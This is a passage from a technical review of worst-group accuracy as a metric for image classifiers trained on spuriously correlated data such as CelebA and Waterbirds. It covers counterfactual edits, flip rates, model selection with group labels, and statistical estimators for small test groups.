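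The 40.7% may not show how much the new head used gender. A head fitted to the ordinary training set also learns a threshold that favors "not blond", and Seo and Han's scaling experiment showed that this can greatly lower WGA on CelebA. The results for Learning from Failure with the penalty also suggest this. Its gender probe was no better than the baseline on average, yet WGA was 60.0% with a biased head and 82.6% with a balanced one. Fitting the new head to equal-sized classes while keeping the link between gender and hair color would separate the effect of gender from that of the threshold.

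The threshold matters less on Waterbirds, where the data used for the correction also make a large difference. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, a 2026 paper, reports a WGA of 90.7% for DFR when the training data included bias-conflicting examples and 15.1% when they did not. For group DRO, the figures were 82.2% and 27.6%. Removing those examples could affect both the backbone and the head, but much of the drop in WGA probably comes from the head, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that a backbone trained without them still recognized birds well on a grey background.

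Deng and colleagues also let the backbone change by continuing ordinary training of each CelebA model for 30 passes through the biased data. Group DRO's WGA fell from 86.3% to 42.6%. With the penalty, WGA fell from 88.0% to 44.4%, so the penalty lost almost all the protection it had given against a new head. DFR with the penalty averaged 63.5% after this training, but with a standard deviation of 12.7 points over three runs. Because a network can relearn gender from the photographs, this test measures how long a correction lasts under renewed training, not what the corrected model relied on before.

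One of their tests does use the original heads. It removes the component of each feature vector that lies along the line between the average feature vectors for men and women, then compares the resulting loss of accuracy in two sets of groups. For JTT on CelebA, the losses differed by 55.5 points, so the head was clearly sensitive to that direction. But more women than men are blond, so the direction also contains information about hair color, and the result cannot be attributed to gender alone.

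The penalty can also remove useful information. With DebiAN, a probe's accuracy at detecting an open mouth fell by 13.2 points, although this trait has little correlation with gender. When new heads were trained on the fixed backbones to detect smiling, the penalty raised WGA for group DRO from 74.0% to 79.6% but lowered it for JTT, DebiAN and Learning from Failure.

### Changing the attribute in the image

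Testing whether a model relies on an attribute requires changing the attribute and running the same model again. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use edited images both to diagnose this reliance and to correct it. They edit an image until the model's prediction changes. A teacher, either a person or another model, then judges whether the edit changed the core feature. If it changed something else, they add the edited image to the training data with its original label and retrain the model.

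On 1,000 CelebA images, this raised group-mean accuracy for hair color from 72.7% to 79.1%. The edits that changed the prediction added or removed makeup before the correction and changed the hair afterwards. These examples suggest that the model relied less on makeup, but Bender and colleagues do not report how often predictions flip when only the spurious attribute changes. A model whose prediction changes with the hair might also still respond to makeup, because finding one edit that changes a prediction does not rule out others.

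Swapping backgrounds tests the model more directly. *Inference Dynamics*, another 2026 paper, pairs each Waterbirds image with a copy that places the same bird on the opposite type of background, taken from the same data split. As a control, Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, also pastes each bird onto a different background of the same type, so any effect of the pasting itself should appear in both versions.

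Mansouri tested ordinary ERM models on waterbirds that originally appeared on water. Accuracy was 92.0% on the original images, 93.2% on new water backgrounds and 40.6% on land backgrounds. The background type therefore changed the prediction for at least 52.6% of these birds, even though the group's accuracy was high. For landbirds on land, the drop was 26.7 points. In the worked model, the figures for waterbirds correspond to a reliance of about 0.86.

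Mansouri also fine-tuned models with a penalty meant to preserve information about the bird that the background cannot explain. The penalty's target measure improved from 0.289 to 0.330 on validation data, but the drop after the swap was 52.9 points, compared with 52.6 for ERM. In a separate experiment with a fixed backbone, adding the penalty to group DRO raised WGA from 67.3% to 69.4%. Mansouri does not treat this gain as evidence of lower sensitivity to the background, and the swap results for the fine-tuned models support that caution.

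Masking part of the image is a rougher test, because a masked image looks unlike any training image. The 2025 paper *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* applies this test to 1,000 Waterbirds test images, using a model that classifies from image segments. Worst-group accuracy was 70.5% on the full image, 78.1% with the background masked and 30.3% with only the background visible. Masking the background raised accuracy on both bias-conflicting groups and lowered it on both bias-aligned groups, as expected if the model had been using the background.

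The background-only images probably still contained some information about the bird. The model classified 97.3% of one bias-aligned group correctly on these images. If the images had contained only background, it should have misclassified nearly all of the other kind of bird on the same background. But its accuracy was at least 30% on both bias-conflicting groups, so parts of the bird or its outline may have remained visible.

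Deng and colleagues report a more encouraging result for their penalty in a separate ImageNet experiment, where they added a watermark to training images with probability 0.5. ERM scored 76.0% on ordinary validation images and 52.6% in the watermark test. With the penalty, the scores were 76.0% and 75.6%. This suggests that the penalty made the network much less sensitive to the watermark. But the watermark was artificial, and the experiment did not compare the change in sensitivity with a gain in worst-group accuracy.

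### Flip rates in corrected face classifiers

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the most useful flip rates for corrected models in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* They used an image editor to change sex-related traits, such as facial hair and jawline, in photographs from two face collections, CelebA and LFW. Five people checked every edit, and 230 of 720 CelebA pairs and 144 of 632 LFW pairs passed. The label was blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW.

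The table gives the share of predictions that changed with the edit. The gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women on the original test set, taken for the label where it is larger. Reweighting weights examples to offset the link between sex and the label. MFD penalizes differences between the feature distributions of men and women. Counterfactual pairing trains the network to give an image and its edited version the same output.

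| Method | CelebA flips | CelebA gap | LFW flips | LFW gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 10.26% | 47.10 | 18.06% | 7.66 |
| Group subsampling | 9.13% | 42.95 | 18.19% | 6.75 |
| Reweighting | 5.50% | 24.21 | 18.68% | 6.92 |
| MFD | 4.61% | 19.00 | 16.07% | 2.15 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.53% | 51.01 | 9.20% | 8.74 |

Jung and colleagues do not report WGA, but the accuracy gap between groups limits how high it can be. If one group's accuracy is 19 points below another's, it cannot exceed 81%. The highest possible WGA on CelebA is therefore 52.9% for ERM, 57.1% for group subsampling and 81.0% for MFD. These models are not comparable with those that score around 90% on the benchmark. Jung and colleagues also excluded models that lost more than 2% of ERM's validation accuracy, which may have kept the corrections mild. There is still little direct evidence about how much models with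 a very high WGA rely on the spurious correlation.

On CelebA, reweighting and MFD each reduced both the gap and the flip rate by roughly half or more. These methods probably reduced reliance on the edited traits, but editing them still changed about one prediction in twenty. On LFW, MFD reduced the gap from 7.66 to 2.15 points, but the flip rate fell only from 18.06% to 16.07%, a difference of about three images. The model then classified men and women with the same label almost equally well, yet changing the traits still flipped about one prediction in six. It seems to still rely on the traits, though the group accuracies mostly don't show it.

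Some of the flips may have other causes. In a second check, reviewers judged that the edits had preserved hair color, gray hair and smiling in 96% of CelebA cases and 94% of LFW cases, so a few edits may have changed the correct answer. The study also lacks a control like Mansouri's, which would show how many predictions change when the editor does not change the person's sex. The checks removed 80% of the edited images of men in CelebA but only 57% of those of women, which left few examples from the group that usually determines WGA. A flip rate depends partly on the decision threshold, as in the worked model.

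Counterfactual pairing shows the opposite pattern. It reduced CelebA flips by three quarters compared with ERM, but the gap between men and women grew from 47.1 to 51.0 points. Jung and colleagues attribute this to hair length, which correlates with sex in the photographs but stays the same when the editor changes the face. Under their assumptions about how images are generated, they prove that if a model's predictions do not change with the edited traits, its gap is at most its sensitivity to a remaining cue such as hair length.

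They then edited hair length directly, which changed 15.27% of predictions for ERM and 20.37% for counterfactual pairing. Counterfactual pairing had therefore made the network less sensitive to the face but more sensitive to the hair. A modified method trains the features of each image and its edited version towards the average of the features that an ERM model gives the two. This brought all three figures below ERM's, with flip rates of 4.44% for sex-related traits and 10.85% for hair length, and a gap of 13.23 points. That gap means its WGA can be at most 86.8%.

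## How the metric depends on group labels

To compute worst-group accuracy (WGA), someone has to label the spurious attribute in every test image. Researchers can also use such labels to train a model and to choose among trained models. Group DRO uses them for training. JTT and Learning from Failure do not, so papers often describe these two methods as needing no group labels. But researchers still have to choose a learning rate, other settings and a stopping time, and they usually keep the combination with the highest WGA on validation images that have these labels.

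Park and colleagues sort earlier methods by the stage at which each needs group labels, then write that "all methods ultimately rely on group information for final model selection". Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, likewise describe a line of methods that need no group annotation "except for model selection".

That exception gives a method a lot of information about the groups. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and trained for 60 passes through CelebA, so they picked each result from about 3,000 pairs of settings and stopping time. A method trained without attribute labels can still benefit from thousands of comparisons based on them.

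### Choosing a model without group labels

To measure how much this choice matters, Idrissi and colleagues also selected the same models by average validation accuracy, which needs no attribute labels. The drop in test WGA, averaged over their four datasets, ranged from 10.4 points for group subsampling to 24.4 for class subsampling, and was 15.6 for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO. Every method selected by average accuracy scored below the 73.5% that ERM reached when selected by WGA, so labels improved WGA more when used to choose a model than when used to train one.

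*Change is Hard* reached a more hopeful conclusion two years later. For many methods, the benchmark compared each stopping rule with an oracle that stops training when test WGA is highest. On six representative datasets, stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy gave a test WGA 15.0 points below the oracle's on average, but stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy reduced the gap to 1.8 points. Neither rule needs attribute labels.

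Both studies find that average accuracy is a poor guide, but Idrissi and colleagues did not test worst-class accuracy as a selection rule. The 1.8-point figure also reflects only the choice of when to stop training, whereas the losses Idrissi and colleagues report include the effect of choosing settings.

Worst-class accuracy works better mainly when the classes differ in size. The table shows how far each rule's worst-group accuracy (WGA) falls below the oracle's on each of the twelve datasets, ordered by how equal the class sizes are. A label entropy of 1 means the classes are the same size.

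| Dataset | Normalized label entropy | Loss, worst-class accuracy | Loss, overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CXRMultisite | 0.12 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| MIMICNotes | 0.45 | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CheXpert | 0.47 | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| CelebA | 0.61 | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 0.67 | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.97 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| NICO++ | 0.98 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| MetaShift | 0.99 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
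| MultiNLI | 0.99 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| ImageNetBG | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Living17 | 1.00 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

Choosing models by worst-class accuracy instead of overall accuracy gains an average of 13.7 points on the six datasets with unequal classes and 1.9 points on the other six. Overall accuracy favors models that neglect the rare class. Worst-class accuracy corrects that bias, but it doesn't directly correct a bias toward models that use the spurious attribute.

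The worked model makes the problem explicit. Suppose the classes are equally large, the threshold is at zero, and a share $p$ of the validation images in each class is bias-aligned. Both classes then have the accuracy

$$p\,\Phi(c+b) + (1-p)\,\Phi(c-b)$$

so worst-class accuracy and overall accuracy are the same number. For a given core strength $c$, it is highest when the reliance is

$$b = \frac{1}{2c}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

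With $p = 0.95$ and $c = 1.5$, the best reliance is 0.98. A model with $b = 1$ has a worst-class accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for a model that ignores the background. The rule would select the first model, although its WGA is 69.1% and the second model's is 93.3%.

At $p = 0.5$ the formula gives $b = 0$, and the rule selects the model that doesn't rely on the spurious attribute. The Waterbirds validation set meets this condition because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds within each class. Selecting a model by worst-class accuracy on this set doesn't use attribute labels directly, but it benefits from the labels used to build the set.

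None of the twelve datasets combines equal classes with a strong spurious correlation. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built several that do. In one, half of the images show breast cancer metastases and half show healthy tissue, and the hospital's color cast agrees with the label in 98% of them. An ERM network classified 99.0% of the 200 validation images correctly, so its worst-class accuracy was at least 98%. Worst-class accuracy would therefore not have revealed the network's failure on a test set with equal groups, where its WGA was 9.2%.

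Another rule that doesn't need attribute labels picks the model with the smallest difference in accuracy between classes, so it can pick a model that does equally badly on every class. Ye and colleagues mention a recent method that uses this rule. In *Change is Hard*, the rule lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.7 points on the six representative datasets but by 27.2 points on NICO++, which has 60 classes.

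### Four values for the same baseline

Four papers report worst-group accuracies of 34.5%, 41.1%, 57.6% and 79.7% for ERM on CelebA. The lowest figure comes from Seo and Han, who used ResNet-18. The other three come from the larger ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, so the 39-point range among those three cannot be due to the network.

| Source | ERM WGA | Settings tried | Model kept |
|---|---:|---|---|
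| Sagawa and colleagues (2019) | 41.1% | Standard regime | Trained until it fits nearly every training image |
| *Change is Hard* | 57.6% | 16 random combinations of learning rate and batch size | Highest validation worst-class accuracy, within 30,000 steps |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7% | 50 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay | Highest validation WGA, within 60 passes through the data |

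The selection rule accounts for some of the spread. When *Change is Hard* assumes that attribute labels are available, it selects models by worst-group accuracy on the test set to find the best result each method can reach. ERM then scores 62.6%, which Park and colleagues reproduce as their baseline. This score is five points higher than under worst-class selection, but still 17 points lower than Idrissi and colleagues' figure.

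Tuning probably explains much of the rest. The five best ERM configurations that Idrissi and colleagues found on CelebA all used a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.1. *Change is Hard* did not vary this penalty for image networks. It also trained for 30,000 steps, which is 12 to 24 passes through CelebA depending on the batch size, while Idrissi and colleagues' best ERM model stopped after about 40 passes.

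A strong penalty has to be combined with a suitable learning rate and stopping time. By itself, it lowered ERM's WGA from 41.1% to 37.8% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, ERM lost 9.4 points on average across their four datasets.

The way a model is selected can reverse a comparison between methods. JTT doesn't use group labels in training, so their availability in *Change is Hard* affects only model selection. On CelebA, JTT scored 48.3% under worst-class selection, 9.3 points below ERM. Under selection by test WGA, it scored 70.0%, 7.4 points above ERM, though this lead is uncertain because JTT's score had a standard deviation of 10.2 across runs.

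The amount of training data doesn't determine the baseline either. Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on a dataset of 800 CelebA images, eight of which showed blond men. Its WGA was 40.6%, close to the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got with a larger, pretrained network and 200 times as many images. Delzer and Bender had made the two hair-color classes equal in size, which probably gave their network a better-placed threshold.

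### Inferred labels under scarce data

If the attribute is unlabelled, a researcher can try to infer it. Delzer and Bender compared corrections using true group labels with the same corrections using labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which looks for images that a model classifies for similar reasons.

SpRAy first computes an explanation map for each image, which gives the contribution of each pixel, or of each internal feature, to the model's output. It then measures how similar each pair of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is, for example by

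$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Treating the maps as a network linked by these similarities, it compresses each one to a few coordinates and clusters them. If a model recognizes some smiling faces by the mouth and others by a watermark, the two kinds should form separate clusters. A person inspects the clusters and decides which ones reflect the spurious attribute.

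The study covers nine datasets. Eight come from four tasks, each in two versions with 800 training and 200 validation images:

- squares whose brightness defines the label, on backgrounds whose brightness goes with it;
- smiling faces with a planted watermark;
- blond hair, with gender as the attribute;
- tissue images from two hospitals.

In the symmetric version of each task, the attribute agrees with the label for 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, the attribute is rare in one class and present in half of the other. In both versions, the smallest groups have eight training images and two validation images. The ninth dataset has 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which a follicle's size correlates with its stage of growth but does not define it.

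Delzer and Bender applied DFR, group DRO and three other corrections to the same ERM network. Two of those three, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, estimate the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the attribute. P-ClArC removes this direction from the features, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output responds to a small move along that direction.

The last correction, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), is the image-editing method that Bender, Delzer and colleagues applied to hair color in CelebA. When an edit changes the prediction, a teacher judges whether the edit also changed the core feature.

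The table averages the published results. The WGA column covers all nine datasets and uses true labels. The group means cover the five datasets for which Delzer and Bender report results with SpRAy labels.

| Method | WGA, true labels | Group mean, true labels | Group mean, SpRAy labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | 22.3% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 35.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 48.4% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
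| P-ClArC | 47.9% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 60.5% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD, no group labels | 63.4% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Even with true labels, DFR and group DRO scored far below their usual benchmark results. For most datasets, DFR had only eight images per group, and they came from the network's own training data instead of a held-out set. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this probably weakened it. With SpRAy labels, DFR kept about a third of its gain in group-mean accuracy, while the other three methods kept over three quarters.

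These averages overstate how well SpRAy works because they leave out the datasets where it failed. It produced no usable labels for either version of the hair-color task, where the cue is gender. Even where it succeeded, Delzer and Bender sometimes needed a long search over its settings, and they doubt that someone who did not already know the cue would have found the same clusters. Groups are easier to infer when the cue is simple. In an experiment with colored digits, Park and colleagues used a different method, and its inferred groups matched the true ones more than 95% of the time.

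In five of the 20 comparisons, the SpRAy labels gave a higher group-mean accuracy than the true labels. For example, RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with SpRAy labels and 79.6% with true labels on the symmetric squares. Wrong labels are unlikely to have improved the correction. Delzer and Bender attribute these reversals mostly to model selection, because they chose models by group-mean accuracy on validation sets with only two images in each minority group. One changed prediction in such a group moves the validation score by 12.5 points. They conclude that model selection is unreliable when minority examples are this scarce.

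The choice of validation metric also matters, because selecting models by group mean can favor one with lower WGA. On the symmetric watermark dataset, group DRO with true labels raised the group mean from 51.3% to 56.3% while WGA fell from 7.3% to 4.8%.

CFKD uses no group labels for training or model selection. It selects the model for which the teacher most often agrees that an edit changed the label. But the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on a version of the data with equal groups, standing in for a human expert. So instead of attribute labels, CFKD needs a teacher that already ignores the cue. It also failed on the asymmetric tissue dataset, where WGA fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

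Errors in inferred labels distort worst-group accuracy more when the group is rare. The CelebA validation set has 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women. Suppose an inference method gets gender right for 84% of the images in each group, the overall rate that Zhang and colleagues reached on CelebA. It would then label 153 men and 460 women as blond men, so three quarters of the inferred group would be women. A model that was right on 40% of blond men and 95% of blond women would appear to have 81% accuracy on blond men. Choosing a model by this score would be much like choosing it by accuracy on the whole blond class.

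### Cues that have no labels

True labels still cover only the attributes that someone chose to record. CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, records mentions of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black and female. Idrissi and colleagues trained models with group DRO on a coarser version that records only whether a comment mentions any of them. The smallest training group in that version has 12,731 comments. *Change is Hard* uses a version that keeps the identities separate, where the smallest group has 1,003. A model that often misjudges comments about one religion could do well on the merged group, because most comments in that group are about other identities.

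A cue outside the labels altogether is harder to notice. Add a second spurious attribute $a_2$, such as the lighting, to the worked model:

$$s = c\,y + b_1 a_1 + b_2 a_2 + \varepsilon$$

The threshold is zero, and only $a_1$, the background, has labels. If the lighting agrees with the label in a share $q$ of the test images in each group, accuracy on the groups with an unusual background is

$$q\,\Phi(c - b_1 + b_2) + (1-q)\,\Phi(c - b_1 - b_2)$$

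With $c = 1.5$, a model that relies only on the background ($b_1 = 1$, $b_2 = 0$) has a WGA of 69.1%. Suppose a correction removes that reliance, but the model comes to rely just as much on the lighting ($b_1 = 0$, $b_2 = 1$). WGA rises to 97.9% if the lighting is as skewed in the test set as a typical training cue ($q = 0.95$), and to 84.3% even if the lighting is evenly balanced. With labels for both attributes, WGA would be 69.1% before and after the correction.

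The labelled score would correctly indicate that the model no longer uses the background, but it would be misleading as evidence that the model now uses the bird. In the experiment with two background colors, Learning from Failure likewise replaced reliance on the left color with reliance on the right.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues studied the problem using UrbanCars, a dataset of photographs in which the type of car is correlated with both the background and another object in the scene. Methods that reduced reliance on one of these cues often increased reliance on the other. Jung and colleagues (2026) found a similar tradeoff in face classifiers, where training against changes to the face made predictions more sensitive to hair length.

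With labels for both the background and the object, a study can report accuracy separately for images where only the background is unusual, only the object is unusual, or both are. This can show whether a model has come to rely less on one cue but more on the other. However, labeling more attributes divides the test images into more and smaller groups. Two yes-or-no attributes and two classes make eight groups, and ten such attributes would make 2,048, many of which would probably have no test images.

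## Sampling error when the smallest group is small

Even with one attribute and two classes, the smallest test group can be too small for a precise score. The CelebA test set has 180 photographs of blond men, so each one changes that group's accuracy by 0.56 points. *ProME* and *HSFM* report WGAs of 89.3% and 89.2% on CelebA, a difference of 0.1 points, which is less than the effect of one photograph.

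### The uncertainty in a single score

The test images in a group are a sample of all the images of that kind that a model might meet. If a trained model has probability $p$ of being right on a random image from the group, its accuracy on $n$ such images varies from sample to sample with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The Wilson interval contains every value of $p$ for which the observed accuracy $\hat p$ is within $z$ standard errors of $p$. For a 95% interval, $z = 1.96$, and the limits are

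$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The table applies the formula to three groups in which a model is right about 88% of the time.

| Group | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blond men, CelebA test set | 158 of 180 | 87.8% | 82.2% to 91.8% |
| Waterbirds on land, test set | 564 of 642 | 87.9% | 85.1% to 90.2% |
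| Waterbirds on land, validation set | 117 of 133 | 88.0% | 81.4% to 92.5% |

The CelebA interval is almost ten points wide. A 40-point gain over ERM is far outside this uncertainty, but the one- or two-point differences between recent methods are well within it.

### Why the lowest of several accuracies is too low

These intervals apply to a group chosen in advance. WGA is instead the accuracy of whichever group scored lowest, and that group tends to have drawn unusually hard test images by chance. The smallest of several noisy estimates is therefore too low on average, as Rajkumar (2022) shows in *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators*.

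Suppose two groups of 180 images both have a true accuracy of 90%. Each observed accuracy has a standard error $\sigma$ of 2.24 points, and the expected value of the lower one is

$$90 - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} = 90 - 1.26 = 88.7\%$$

The bias shrinks quickly if one group is clearly worse. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the true accuracies and $\theta$ the standard error of the observed difference. With a normal approximation, the expected minimum differs from the lower true accuracy by

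$$\delta\,\Phi(-\delta/\theta) - \theta\,\varphi(\delta/\theta)$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution.

| True accuracies, 180 images each | Expected minimum | Bias |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% and 90% | 88.7% | −1.3 points |
| 85% and 90% | 84.9% | −0.1 points |
| 80% and 90% | 80.0% | 0.0 points |

If true accuracy is 90% in all four groups, the expected WGA at the actual test-group sizes is about 88.9% on CelebA and 89.0% on Waterbirds. An ERM model usually has one group that is clearly worst, so its WGA has almost no bias. When a correction makes the group accuracies nearly equal, the measured WGA is about a point too low. This bias makes published gains for such corrections slightly too small.

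Tuning biases the chosen model's validation score upward. Suppose 50 combinations of settings all give a true accuracy of 85% on blond men, and that this is clearly the worst group. On the 182 blond men in the CelebA validation set, each score has a standard error of 2.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 50 scores would be about 91% on average. All the models see the same images, so their errors are correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.75 the best score would average 88%. The chosen model would still average 85% on new images. The test score is free of this bias only if nobody uses the test set to choose the model. *Change is Hard* does use it that way for its best-case results, so they have the same bias.

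### Variation between training runs

The "±" in a results table usually describes how much the score changes when the same method is trained again, rather than the sampling error from the test set. Idrissi and colleagues report standard deviations over five runs, which reflect differences in the order of the training data, the random choice of examples in subsampling, and the random starting weights of the last layer. The table compares these standard deviations with the standard error from the test sample, calculated for a single model assuming that the worst group is blond men in CelebA and one of the 642-image groups in Waterbirds.

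| Method | CelebA, between runs | CelebA, test sample | Waterbirds, between runs | Waterbirds, test sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 3.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| JTT | 7.7 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Class resampling | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Group subsampling | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Group DRO | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 1.3 |

How much a score varies between training runs does not show how much it would vary between test samples, or vice versa. JTT's Waterbirds score of 85.6% ± 0.2 varies little between runs, but another sample of test images could easily move it by more than a point. On CelebA, JTT's results depend more on the training run than on the test sample.

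More runs on the same 180 images cannot reveal the error from the test sample. Write the accuracy of run $r$ as

$$A_r = \pi + S + R_r$$

where $\pi$ is the method's average accuracy on all images of this kind, $S$ is the error from having these particular test images, and $R_r$ is the variation specific to the run. $S$ is the same in every run, so it cancels when we compare runs. For example, if three runs all classify the same 158 men correctly, their standard deviation is zero, but the Wilson interval for each run is still 82% to 92%. Averaging $k$ runs divides the variance of $R_r$ by $k$ and leaves $S$ unchanged.

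The standard deviations are also rough estimates. If scores vary normally between runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five runs, and from 0.5 to 6.3 times with three. The true value for Group DRO on Waterbirds, estimated at 3.4 points, could therefore be from about 2 to 10.

Hyperparameter settings add further variation. Among the five best combinations that Idrissi and colleagues found on CelebA, WGA varied by 5.4 points for ERM and 5.8 for JTT, but only 0.8 for group DRO. They conclude that methods that use group labels are less sensitive to these settings, so a smaller search would find good ones.

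### Comparing two methods on the same images

Two methods tested on the same images share some of their sampling error, since a blurred photograph is hard for both. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) point out in *meval* that comparing models on one test set is a paired problem, which calls for different statistics than comparing separate groups.

McNemar's test accounts for the pairing by using only the images on which the two models disagree. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. In every row of the invented results below, model A is right on 148 of the 180 blond men (82.2%) and model B on 160 (88.9%).

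| Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 148 | 0 | 12 | 20 | 0.0005 |
| 140 | 8 | 20 | 12 | 0.036 |
| 128 | 20 | 32 | 0 | 0.13 |

The same two scores can give strong or weak evidence that B is better, depending on how much the models' errors overlap. A test that treats the two sets of predictions as independent samples would give p = 0.07 in every row.

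If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of images that only A or only B gets right, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_A + n_B - \frac{(n_B - n_A)^2}{n}}$$

In the middle row, the standard error is 2.9 points, so the gain of 6.7 points has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 12.3. Calculating this standard error requires each model's prediction for each image, so the two published worst-group accuracies are not enough.

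The test compares two particular trained networks. To compare the methods behind them, a researcher has to train several networks with each method and resample both the runs and the images. The worst group may also differ between methods, for example if A is worst on waterbirds on land and B on landbirds on water. The two WGAs then come from different images, which cannot be paired. A simple solution is to resample the whole test set within groups, recompute both WGAs each time and look at the spread of their difference. This resampling does not remove the downward bias from taking the minimum over groups.

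### Estimators for small groups

Rajkumar describes two ways to deal with the bias of the minimum. They were designed for a related measure, the lowest success rate of any group divided by the highest, but also apply to WGA. The first, cross-fitting, splits the test data into several parts. For each part, it finds the worst group on all the other parts and measures that group's accuracy on that part, then averages the results. Because it uses different images to choose the group and to measure its accuracy, chance errors in the choice do not carry over into the measurement.

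When two groups both have a true accuracy of 90%, cross-fitting gives 90% on average. When the accuracies differ, it sometimes selects the better group instead of the worse one, which biases the estimate upward. With true accuracies of 85% and 90%, and 180 images per group split into five parts, it selects the better group about 10% of the time and averages 85.5%. The ordinary minimum averages 84.9%, which is closer to the true 85%.

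The second replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation:

$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_g e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{acc}_g}$$

The smooth minimum approaches the true minimum as $\alpha$ grows. Normal intervals can fail for the exact minimum when groups tie, but they work for the smooth version in large samples if $\alpha$ stays well below the square root of the sample size. Rajkumar's simulations used a million observations. With two groups of 180 images, the square root of the total is only 19, and at $\alpha = 19$ the smooth minimum of 90% and 90% is 86.4%. That 3.6-point error is larger than the bias the approximation is meant to avoid.

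Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, study measures of how much accuracy differs between groups, such as the gap between the best and worst. Noise makes groups look more different than they are, so these measures are too high on average. For the variance between $K$ groups, the excess has a simple form:

$$E[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

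where $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s accuracy. If all four CelebA groups had a true accuracy of 90%, their observed accuracies would still have a typical spread of 1.2 points. Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias.

Lum and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test data, often miss the true value because resampling adds a second layer of noise. Their "double-corrected" estimator of the spread between groups removes both layers. On a census income dataset, standard measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected estimates did not. The correction requires an unbiased accuracy estimate for each group and a good estimate of its standard error. The estimator cannot replace WGA because it measures the spread between groups, and part of that spread may come from differences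 between the classes.

Other estimators use data from related groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example with 5,000 patients, of whom 620 are women over 80 but only six are Hispanic women over 80. The paper's method predicts each group's accuracy from its attributes and their combinations, with a penalty that shrinks effects the data do not support. Its estimates were considerably more accurate than those based on each group's data alone, especially for small groups.

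However, the penalty could hide a spurious correlation. In the worked model with $c = 2$, $b = 1$ and $t = 0$, accuracy is 99.9% on both bias-aligned groups and 84.1% on both bias-conflicting groups, so it depends only on whether the label and background agree. If the penalty removed the effect of that agreement, the estimated accuracy would be 92.0% for every group. An analyst can avoid this by including agreement between label and background as a separate attribute.

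*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a group's true accuracy is the sum of a common effect, an effect for each attribute and effects for their combinations, all normally distributed. Its estimate falls between the group's measured accuracy and the accuracy this statistical model predicts. If a group of 180 images scores 80% with a standard error of 3 points, and the statistical model predicts 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimate is 82.6%. SureMap sets the size of each effect by minimizing an estimate of its error that can be computed without knowing the true accuracies. It can also use results from other organizations testing the same classifier.

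SureMap matched or beat strong alternatives in tests by Khodak and colleagues, but it assumes that the score on a single prediction has the same variance in every group, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. When predictions are scored as correct or incorrect, this variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the group's accuracy, so it is 21 times as large at 70% accuracy as at 99%. SureMap may therefore understate the uncertainty in its accuracy estimate for a poorly served group.

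Sutariya and Petersen's meval toolbox, released in December 2025, keeps the groups separate. It computes Wilson intervals for accuracy, tests differences between groups by shuffling group membership, and corrects for the number of tests. Users can set a minimum group size, which avoids very noisy estimates but may exclude the group that matters most.

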